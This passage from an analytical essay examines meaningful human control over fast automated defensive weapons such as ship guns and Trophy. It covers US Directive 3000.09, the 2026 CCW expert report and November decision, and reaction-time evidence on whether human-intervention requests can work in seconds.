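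The other gap concerns Trophy, because no supervisor can abort an interception when the rocket arrives in 0.2 seconds. The crew can switch the system off beforehand, but for any single rocket it works at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid. Banning one of the least controversial automated weapons in service would be odd, so the sensible answer is to count the off switch as level 4 supervision, though level 4 then guarantees much less about any particular shot than its wording suggests.

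#### Deciding in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that people deliberate in advance about what a weapon may do in situations where no one will have time to think, and record their decisions in an "advance control directive". People can train themselves to react faster, but they cannot speed up careful moral reasoning to match a machine. The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to specify what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

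Writing the directive would take a lot of preparation. Commanders would work with the weapon during development, trials and exercises until they knew how it behaved. For a fast weapon, they would run engagements in slowed-down simulation and work through each decision, including the probabilities. The directive would then act as an explicit contract, which lawyers could examine after an incident.

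The crew of the anchored warship might practice against a hundred simulated boats, including ferries and boats carrying captives or people fleeing. The ship's directive might let the gun fire at missiles at any time, but at small craft only while the port is closed. Once the camera shows people on a small craft's deck, firing at it would also require an officer's approval. This would be clearly better than relying on a setting that somebody chose in a hurry.

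The comparison with medicine fails on consent, because a patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, whereas the captives on the boat have not agreed to the crew's directive. Advance care directives also work badly when an illness takes a form that nobody foresaw, and an enemy will be looking for situations the crew did not foresee. Devitt accepts that a contract may not explain every action of a complex system, and leaves open which actions a directive should prohibit. A crew could therefore write a clear directive to destroy everything within 500 meters, and others could use it to identify who was responsible for that decision, even if the decision was a bad one.

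#### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's title phrase for a broader proposal. They think "control" suits machines that need close direction, and that insisting on it will stop armed forces from benefiting from more capable ones. They would rather start from "mission command", a philosophy rooted in the Prussian army and adopted by NATO and many Western militaries. Under mission command, a commander states an operation's purpose, the intended result and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to work out the details but remains responsible.

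This argument has some merit, because the military already accepts that commanders don't supervise every shot their soldiers fire. But mission command works because a subordinate can understand an order's purpose and recognize when following it literally would defeat that purpose. A sailor ordered to "protect the ship, and don't kill people who are running away" can apply that order to a boat nobody anticipated, but Phalanx can't, because it has only speeds, distances and predicted paths. Hepworth and colleagues concede part of this. When they compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, they answer "Yes and No" for several of them. If a machine can't understand the commander's intent, the commander has to turn that intent into fixed rules, which are much the same as an advance control directive.

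Hepworth and colleagues follow Australian doctrine in treating trust as a result of demonstrated competence at a particular task. Many tests may justify trusting a gun against missiles even if it has no record against crowded boats.

All four accounts can accept a defense against rockets in which people make the real decision before the rocket appears. They disagree about the boat, because they differ on whether a judgment made hours earlier can still be a judgment about the five people on deck. Tracking requires that someone or something respond to those people. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception must be revised before it gives a clear answer. The command-based accounts could permit automatic fire if the officers who authorized it had thought hard enough beforehand.

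### What the United States requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". In a 2018 paper for international talks, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. It also said that people can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

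The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot. It requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt, training for operators, and controls that people can readily understand. Those who authorize or operate the weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not select new targets by itself.

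One provision relevant to fast defense requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose the warship's crew limits the gun to a sector of open water, and the boat swerves in front of a ferry terminal. The gun must then end the engagement or get the crew's input. Whether requesting input is useful with a few seconds left depends on how the request works and on what the gun does if nobody answers.

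This safeguard protects people only if the commander's constraints take account of them. If the crew limits the time and area of fire but sets no limits relating to people on deck, the gun can stay within every limit while firing on captives. The gun may also be unable to detect that it has broken a limit. A constraint such as "do not fire on civilian craft" gives little protection if the software can't tell civilian craft from military ones.

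#### Which weapons need senior review

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and that the department has planned adequate tests. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

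Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that select materiel targets for local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. These systems must be defending either an installation with people in it or the crewed vehicle or vessel that carries them. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, which could include an unmanned patrol boat.

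The warship's gun in veto mode would probably be exempt because it defends a crewed ship, the attack is time-critical, and the boat would probably count as materiel. The gun would lose the exemption in fully automatic mode because nobody would be supervising it. Automatic return fire at the courtyard beside the school probably wouldn't be exempt either, since destroying a launch site doesn't intercept the rocket.

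The exemption makes sense for missile defense, where senior officials would have little to add to decades of experience. It works less well when engineers adapt a familiar gun to a new class of target, such as boats, which may have people aboard. The reasons for trusting the gun against missiles no longer apply. An exempt weapon still has to meet the directive's standards on testing, law and human judgment, but no senior official outside the program has to consider how it will treat boats with people aboard.

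#### Is the directive still in force?

President Trump signed a national security memorandum in June 2026 that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua report that draws on The Washington Post. The government had not published a new version by late September. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known public version, though the department may have replaced it between late September and December. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul.

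In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of recent guidance on counter-drone weapons. The memo aims to reform the department's historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). These approvals cover equipment and do not permit a gun to fire by itself.

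Fielding automated defenses faster may affect civilians. Delay can be deadly, because a base that is waiting for a defense may lose people to a drone that the defense would have stopped. But the months before fielding also give testers time to find out where a gun's stray rounds land, or how often it mistakes a journalist's drone for an attacker. The harm from cutting those tests is easier to overlook, because the people harmed are usually not in the army that buys the gun.

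### What the Geneva experts agreed

The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts held 30 days of formal meetings on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument", which states might later turn into a treaty or something weaker.

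The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives the draft as it stood on December 18, 2025. The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026 (early on September 5 by actual clock time). The comparison below takes the report's definition from EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the deletions from Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), and the rest from the chair's summary in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

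| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention | Systems capable of doing this "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgment, in that order |
| Law that people's control must uphold | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict (chair); only humanitarian law (Human Rights Watch) |
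| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference deleted |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | None of these words, but those responsible must be able to anticipate and control effects | References deleted |

States added the last row's four words to the draft report after December and later removed them. In August, the ICRC (2026) was still praising a draft paragraph that required all four, which it saw as a practical complement to the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. By the chair's account, the adopted report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. An officer would therefore need some idea of what the gun will do near a ferry, but the report no longer expressly requires that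 the gun behave reliably or that anyone be able to reconstruct afterwards why it fired.

#### Which defensive weapons paragraph 25 covers

Paragraph 25 of the report contains the definition, which diplomats call a "characterization" to avoid committing themselves. Before the group adopted it, the chair said, according to a United Nations transcript, that it covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of their main function or the purpose of their design. The group had considered proposals that relied on those two criteria but did not adopt them. A ship's gun designed only to stop missiles would therefore seem to qualify if it can also hit a crewed boat.

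The chair also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" only if they determine the grouping themselves, for example by picking out a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects within it to engage, the system still counts as autonomous. Four boats that an officer has watched leave an enemy base would be a specific group. "Any small craft inside 500 meters" would be a category, so a gun with that setting falls within paragraph 25. This is close to the US distinction between a particular flotilla and fast boats in general.

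The boundary of an autonomous weapon is less clear when several machines work together. Aurel Sari notes in EJIL: Talk! that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the report requires only that they operate together. A harbor radar that sometimes sends tracking data to a warship might then count as part of an autonomous weapon. If so, a state might have to review the radar's legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The chair thought the old and new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it.

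#### The argument over seconds

The group spent much of its last week on whether people must be able to intervene while a weapon is operating. The chair had raised the issue the year before. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier.

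During the final session, Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected, citing air defense. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate argued that when threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. The delegate concluded that Ireland's wording implied constant human control, which would be impossible in practice and contradict the idea of autonomy.

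Norway replied that the wording did not imply this. If the law requires someone to make a judgment at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. On this reading, nobody has to be able to recall an interceptor in the last half second. But if the port reopens and the crew judges that the small-craft setting has become unlawful, they must be able to change it. Norway added that a judgment before activation may not be enough, because the duty of constant care can require people to reassess as circumstances change.

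Norway's answer deals with most of Singapore's objection, but it doesn't settle what happens if circumstances change within the same few seconds, for instance if captives stand up on a boat that the gun is already firing at. The law requires the officer to stop the attack if it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive, and the officer can't do that if the gun fires too fast for anyone to notice the change.

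Pakistan did not want a commander's diligence alone to satisfy the requirement, because a diligent commander might still have no means of restraining the weapon. On the warship, for example, an officer who studies the manual, watches the screen and presses "stop" has taken care, but doesn't have control if the console takes eight seconds to respond.

Israel objected to a clause requiring people to determine, from the anticipated effects, that using the weapon would comply with the law. Its delegate feared that this might demand a human determination for each use, and preferred to require only that the use be lawful. This weaker requirement would give states more freedom in how they organize defenses. But it would also treat a crew whose gun happened to spare civilians the same as a crew that had worked out beforehand that its gun would spare them, even though only the second crew has a reason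 to expect the same result next time.

The ICRC took a position between these. It agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It regarded the draft's practical measures, such as limits on area and duration, as a minimum. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria asked the group to restore the December draft's limit on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. Under such a limit, the ship's gun might stop two boats and then wait for an officer before engaging a third. The same limit would work poorly against missiles in a saturation attack, so a crew would want a separate limit for each kind of target.

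#### Paragraph 36 and Turkey's statement

Paragraph 36 of the final report, which deals with control, reorders the December draft's phrase "human judgement and control" to put control first. Delegates argued over the change for days. Israel had argued that the old phrase was likely to be read as ongoing human control over the machine's operation. Norway, which already considered the old phrase a major concession, was very skeptical of the reversal, and Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" in front of it might suggest that a machine could control itself.

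Hours before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that it read paragraph 36(d) as not precluding "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", such as self-protection and navigation. It also understood that the text does not require constant direct control or create new legal standards. No one else asked to speak when the chair invited further comments.

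Turkey's reading is hard to fault for a gun that fires only at missiles. It is more troubling for the boat, because the warship would be defending itself there too, so an officer's earlier decision to set the gun for small craft would count as prior authorization. The five people on deck would have only the protection that the officer had thought to include. Turkey's view can't bind other governments, but it shows how two countries could accept the same paragraph and operate their guns quite differently.

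#### What disappeared on the last day

The final changes came late and mostly out of public view. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on September 4 that US and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. Tan's account of the Washington Post investigation describes a closed session, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

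IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the deleted provisions included a requirement for humans to review military targets selected by an AI system. That would have been a substantial safeguard for an offensive weapon when there are hours to review a target. Applied to every target, it would have required approval mode for the ship's gun and ruled out Trophy, so fast defensive weapons would have needed some exception. The published accounts do not show whether the deleted wording included one.

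Tan adds that several of the deleted provisions resemble ones in the US directive. The United States might want to keep such requirements as its own policy, which it can revise, without accepting them as international standards. It might also have been preparing to loosen the directive. The revised directive should make it easier to tell which, once it is published.

### The November 2026 decision

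The CCW's 128 member states met from November 16 to decide what to do with the experts' work. A large group wanted to start negotiating a legally binding protocol, the convention's sixth. The conference instead gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. States will not decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

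Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed through the final night of talks. The original proposal was to "negotiate" a protocol. This became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still had states negotiating an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three terms, and by 3:30 the states were to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favors a treaty, argues that this gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules. It does, but the consensus rule gives every other member the same veto.

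The United States favored voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. During the September talks, it also proposed that people could carry out their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using a weapon. This proposal fits the US directive and would allow most existing defenses.

Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with humanitarian law but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. He also thought that autonomous weapons could reduce the harmful effects of force. The position has some merit for missile defense, where navies already use very different procedures. But if each state may decide what counts as control, other states have little basis for objecting to a gun that fires on boats with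 nobody watching.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98, although JURIST describes that figure as including states merely open to negotiating. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining issues. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" given the consensus rule.

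Even if the September text became law, it would fall short of what some campaigners want. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36 criticizes an earlier draft for not banning autonomous weapons that target people, but concedes that states are unlikely to agree on such a ban soon.

The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In its paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. Under these proposals, defensive weapons could still fire automatically at missiles, rockets and shells. A sentry gun could not select and shoot a person on its own, but one that only alerts an operator would still be allowed.

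The ICRC's restriction would bar the gun from engaging the fast boat automatically if it was a fishing boat that someone had filled with explosives, because it would be a military objective only through its use. An officer would have to choose it as a target. The gun could automatically engage a purpose-built explosive drone boat, which would be a military objective by nature, but the two may look similar on radar. Navies would probably object that attackers will choose fishing boats for that reason. The restriction leaves ships open to this tactic because fishing boats are also the most likely to have civilians aboard.

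## Can a mandatory request for human intervention work in the time available?

In a human-intervention request, an automated weapon refers a doubtful case to an operator before continuing. The ICRC's proposals would in effect require one before the warship's gun fired at a fishing boat, and the US directive already requires a weapon that can't stay within its commander's limits to stop or ask for more input. Such a request protects people only if someone can give a useful answer before the threat arrives. Nobody can do that for a rocket fired from 50 meters away, but an officer often can for a boat, unless the gun sends the request late or sends ten at once.

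### What triggers a request and what the operator sees

A gun might send a request because its software has low confidence in identifying an object, because its camera has detected people, or because firing would exceed a limit such as the permitted sector. The first trigger would produce no request if the software misidentified an object with high confidence. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that machine-learning systems can make such mistakes in scenes unlike their training data. Detecting people is a better trigger for the boat, because the gun would then send a request even if its software reported high confidence that the boat was attacking. People below deck would still not trigger a request.

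Circumstances can also change after an officer has approved a shot. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) gives the example of negotiators agreeing to a ceasefire after the approval but before the attack. Even a strike on an authorized target could then count as "unintended". A gun's sensors can't detect a ceasefire, so the crew needs a quick way to withdraw an approval.

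Whether the officer has time to intervene depends largely on how early the request is sent. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports tests in which two partly automated cars asked their drivers to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane. The cars sent the request when they reached a limit, but the drivers needed it well before then. A gun that sends its request when the boat crosses the 500-meter line has the same problem. With a 400-meter safety limit, the officer has 5 seconds to respond, compared with 24 if the request had been sent when the boat turned at 900 meters.

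The display should focus on what the software interprets badly. For the boat, it should show the camera picture of the five figures, the boat's recent track, the seconds left, and what the gun will do if nobody answers. A bare score is much less useful. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* imagines a naval intelligence officer who has time to read that a fast attack craft scores 94 percent, but not to ask what accounts for the other 6 percent. The military research center JAPCC, in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, argues that training cannot make up for confusing displays.

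The designers also have to decide how long the system waits and what it does if nobody answers. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows how easily this can go wrong, using software assistants that could reschedule a research group's meetings. When an early version asked its user what to do, it would wait indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted alone, and one assistant then wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

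Their solution was to plan the whole sequence in advance. In their notation, "H(5)A" gives the human five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A planner can also insert a "D" action, which postpones the deadline but has a drawback, such as delaying the meeting by 15 minutes. For the gun, the plan might be to give the officer eight seconds, fire a warning burst, and then give the officer eight more. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) still recommends building on such strategies for today's AI agents.

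### How long people take to answer

Pressing a button when something appears on a screen is almost the simplest response a person can make. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured how long this took 1,469 people. The average was 0.231 seconds, or 0.213 after they subtracted equipment delays, so the rocket fired from 50 meters would arrive before the average person had pressed the button. The participants had a finger on the button and knew that a target would appear every second or two.

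Choosing between two buttons takes longer. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), the same researchers asked 1,466 people to press one button for a blue letter P and another for letters that differed in color or shape. The average response took 0.55 seconds, and 6.5 percent of responses were wrong. An officer could therefore press "fire" or "hold" many times in a missile's 18 seconds, but could do so without making a decision about the target. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the US delegation's argument in Geneva that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any.

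Taking over from an automated car is closer to what the officer has to do. When the car reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over, and researchers measure the time until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which study averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A system designed for the average driver will give too little time to the sizable minority who are much slower.

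A driver who takes over from an automated system may not yet understand the traffic. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people videos of highway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the positions and relative speeds of the cars. Accuracy leveled off at 7 to 12 seconds for positions but was still improving at 20 seconds for speeds. The paper also cites a simulator study in which drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to match drivers who had been in control all along at detecting a hidden pedestrian hazard. In research cited by *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7.

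Set against the earlier cases, these measurements suggest roughly the following.

| Case | Time left | What a person could plausibly do |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired at a tank from 50 meters | 0.2 seconds | Nothing |
| Boat that appears from behind a freighter at 500 meters | 5 seconds | Press a button and perhaps notice people on deck |
| Missile detected at 6 kilometers | 18 seconds, or about 12 after a 6-second equipment delay | Answer one request and check one fact |
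| Boat that turns toward the ship at 900 meters | 24 seconds | Look properly at the deck and order one warning |
| Boat detected at 2,000 meters | 80 seconds | Study the camera picture, call the boat, warn it and look again |

An officer could respond faster or slower than the drivers in these studies. The drivers may have been reading or watching a video, while a trained officer on watch may already be looking at the boat and doesn't have to take over the aiming. But drivers face a familiar scene and are trying to avoid a collision, and they don't have to decide whether to kill someone. Liang and colleagues add that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies similar figures to people who supervise driverless vehicles remotely, and their work at a screen is closer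 to the officer's.

Experts can also see a lot at a glance. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second found 70 percent of obvious cancers and 30 percent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they found 98 percent and 74 percent. Hands that may be tied behind someone's back would be a subtle case, unlike a crowd of children on deck.

Danger can keep growing after a person takes control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,031 real takeovers in which a car was closing on the one ahead. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. Many drivers presumably took over because the gap was already shrinking, so this doesn't show that the takeovers caused the danger. But it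 is a good reason for the gun to keep tracking and aiming while it waits for a human response.

#### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defenses such as Trophy. The group argues that people can't gain even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds, and that extra time helps less after about seven.

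The proposal cites Lu and colleagues, but their results support the seven-second figure only for judging the positions of cars. Judgments of speed kept improving for at least 20 seconds, and an officer has to infer the boat's intent largely from how it moves. Five seconds might be enough to notice a ferry's markings, but probably not to work out who is on a speedboat. The group calls five seconds a minimum and would allow longer waits where there are many civilians. For the boat that appears at 500 meters, a five-second delay would use all the available time, so the ship would need the waiver.

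### When a request is worth the wait

A request is worth sending if the following holds:

**probability of a timely answer × harm avoided by better judgment > harm added by waiting**

This is a simplified version of the model that Scerri and colleagues built. For each moment, their model subtracts the loss from the delay so far from the value of an answer, then multiplies the result by the chance of an answer at that moment. It then adds up the results for all moments. The harm avoided is the difference between what the operator would decide and what the machine would do alone, and it can be negative. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, note that human advice sometimes made a team of software agents perform worse in disaster-response simulations. They point out that a person may have a good overall view but lack accurate, timely information about each agent's surroundings.

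In the corrected version of the earlier boat calculation, an innocent boat carries five civilians and a successful attack kills ten sailors. If the probability of attack is 0.7, the gun would fire if left alone, and the expected number of deaths would be 2.9.

Suppose an officer who looks at the camera recognizes an innocent boat 60 percent of the time, but mistakes an attacking boat for an innocent one 10 percent of the time. Recognizing innocent boats saves 0.3 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.9 lives on average. Holding fire on an attacker leads to 5 expected deaths instead of 2, so the officer's mistakes add 0.7 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.21 deaths on average. The officer's judgment therefore prevents a net 0.69 expected deaths.

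If the ship detects the boat at 2,000 meters, the gun can wait 20 seconds at little risk. Suppose the officer has a 0.8 probability of answering in that time, and the delay makes an attack 2 percentage points more likely to succeed. The request then avoids an expected 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55 deaths, while waiting adds 0.7 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.14, so the request is clearly worth sending. If the ship detects the boat at 500 meters, a three-second wait might give only a 0.2 probability of an answer and make an attack 20 percentage points more likely to succeed. The request then avoids an expected 0.14 deaths, while waiting adds 1.4.

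The same reasoning suggests how long the gun should wait for the officer. If the officer has a 10 percent chance of answering in each further second, waiting one more second prevents about 0.07 deaths on average. Waiting also causes roughly that many deaths once the extra second makes an attack one percentage point more likely to succeed, so the gun should stop waiting at about that point. This will happen sooner in rough seas, when the gun may need several bursts.

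When a missile is approaching a ship, waiting for an officer to intervene usually risks more lives than it saves. Suppose a hit would kill 20 sailors, and waiting six seconds deprives the ship of its second shot, making a hit 5 percentage points more likely. The wait then adds one expected death. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the missile is really a friendly aircraft with two people aboard, even an officer who never made a mistake would prevent only 0.002 expected deaths. But if the ship is beneath an airline route and there is a 1 in 50 chance that the object is an airliner carrying 150 people, the same officer would prevent 3 expected deaths. The request would then be worthwhile even if the officer answered in time in only half of cases. Real officers do make mistakes, and to recognize an airliner in a few seconds they would need information that the gun lacked, such as the airliner's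 flight plan.

Firing without an answer doesn't become lawful because an answer is unlikely. McFarland observes in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that humanitarian law doesn't specify a particular kind of intervention, but that people must be able to intervene enough to meet their duties. If nobody has verified that the boat is a military objective, it remains unverified when the officer is too busy to answer.

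### Ten threats at once

In a saturation attack, the officer has to divide the same few seconds among all the threats. If ten missiles arrive together, about 12 usable seconds remain after the equipment delay. Drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to begin responding, and at that rate the officer would get to four of the missiles. At the speed measured in the blue P experiment, the officer could press a button for all ten in 5.5 seconds, but without examining any of them. At that experiment's error rate, there would be about a 49 percent chance of at least one wrong press.

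The table shows how many of ten simultaneous requests one officer could answer, depending on how long each takes. It doesn't account for the time the gun needs to engage the targets, so the real numbers would be lower.

| Case | Usable time | Answered at 5 seconds each | Answered at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles detected at 6 kilometers | 12 seconds | 2 | 1 |
| Boats that turn at 900 meters | 24 seconds | 4 | 2 |
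| Boats detected at 2,000 meters | 80 seconds | 10 | 8 |

If the officer needs ten seconds for each boat and the boats turn at 900 meters, the probability of answering any particular request in time is only 0.2. The expected benefit per boat falls from 0.55 to 0.14, which would not justify even the small risk of waiting in the 2,000-meter case. Five officers could cover all ten boats if each examined a different two. One officer could also approve fire on the whole group, but might then fail to notice the one boat with captives aboard.

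The order of the requests matters too. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied AI agents that handle purchases and share one busy manager. They showed that no policy that looks at each task separately is always best, because answering one question delays the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and it cut costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three standard rules. Those percentages wouldn't carry over to a warship, since a late purchase only gets gradually more expensive. But in their model an agent withdraws its question if it finds the answer first, and that feature would transfer well. If a boat turns away, the request about it should disappear from the officer's screen.

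An attacker can lengthen the queue of requests on purpose. If the system must request human intervention whenever it detects people, a few cheap boats carrying mannequins could keep the officer busy while the real attack approaches.

### What happens if nobody answers

A gun that holds fire when the officer doesn't answer protects possible captives from a shot that nobody has considered, but it leaves the crew undefended whenever the officer is overloaded, injured or cut off from the console. In the boat example, holding fire leads to 3.5 expected deaths and firing to 2.9, so each unanswered request adds 0.6 expected deaths. With a 0.2 probability of no answer, this adds 0.12 to the expected harm from sending the request, bringing the total to 0.26. That is still well below the benefit of 0.55 when the ship detects the boat early.

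These figures rest on the unrealistic assumption that the enemy won't adapt to the rule. An enemy who learns that people on deck trigger a request, and that the gun holds fire if nobody answers, can stop it from firing by keeping the officer from answering, for example by sending several boats or jamming the link to the console. This makes captives more useful to the attacker, so a default meant to protect civilians could put more of them on boats. It is hard to predict how often this would happen, but a navy that publicly adopted the rule would be taking that risk.

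Letting the gun fire if the officer doesn't respond removes this incentive, but it reduces the request to a chance to veto. The request still has some use as an alarm because it directs the officer's attention to the right screen. But a government that called this "mandatory human intervention" would mislead the public, since the gun can fire without anyone intervening.

A single default for every target is hard to defend. With the same numbers but a 0.5 probability of attack, holding fire leads to 2.5 expected deaths and firing to 3.5, so holding fire becomes the better default. A crew could set the gun to fire at missiles if no one answers the request, but to hold fire if the target is a small craft with people visible. The crew could also make the default change with distance, so that an unanswered request triggers a horn and lights at 900 meters and a warning burst at 700 meters. Even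 with these milder steps, someone must decide in advance whether the gun fires if the request is still unanswered at 400 meters.

The Modern War Institute at West Point recommends an asymmetric rule: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." For the gun, this could mean losing permission to fire at small craft as soon as its camera detects people, and regaining it only when an officer restores it. The officer would have to know exactly which commands do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that in the 2003 Iraq war, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, but the order automatically triggered an engagement.

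### Too many false requests

Suppose 200 small craft pass the anchored warship each day and the gun sends the crew a request about 1 in 20 of them. The officers will answer ten requests a day, or about 3,650 a year. If there is one real attack in that year, nearly all the requests will be about harmless boats. The officers may get into the habit of pressing "hold" and press it again when the attack comes. After an attack on a nearby ship, the habit could switch to pressing "fire", and an officer might then fire on a family in a speedboat.

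Evidence from driving gives some support to this worry. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may take an early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. They conclude that outcomes improve as the warning time rises above what the driver needs, but worsen if it becomes too long. This is a problem for the gun because an early request leaves more time for judgment but comes when the boat has done less to distinguish itself from harmless traffic.

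Liang and colleagues suggest setting the warning time to the driver's predicted response time plus a buffer. A ship could similarly mark a boat quietly on the display at 2,000 meters and send a request only if the boat turned toward the ship. The crew could also run drills that mix simulated attacks into ordinary harbor traffic to check whether officers still look before they answer. A stricter trigger would help by reducing the number of requests, but it would miss more boats that deserve a second look.

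### Other ways to gain time or reduce harm

#### Earlier warning and exclusion zones

Detecting a threat 1,000 meters farther away adds 50 seconds against the boat but only about 3 against the missile, and checking the warning may use up some of that time. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes this argument about AI that would detect nuclear missile launches faster. A false alarm could be so disastrous that people would have to verify the AI's output, which might take as long as the AI had saved. A mistake about the boat would do far less harm, so a quicker check may be enough, but the officer still needs some time to make it.

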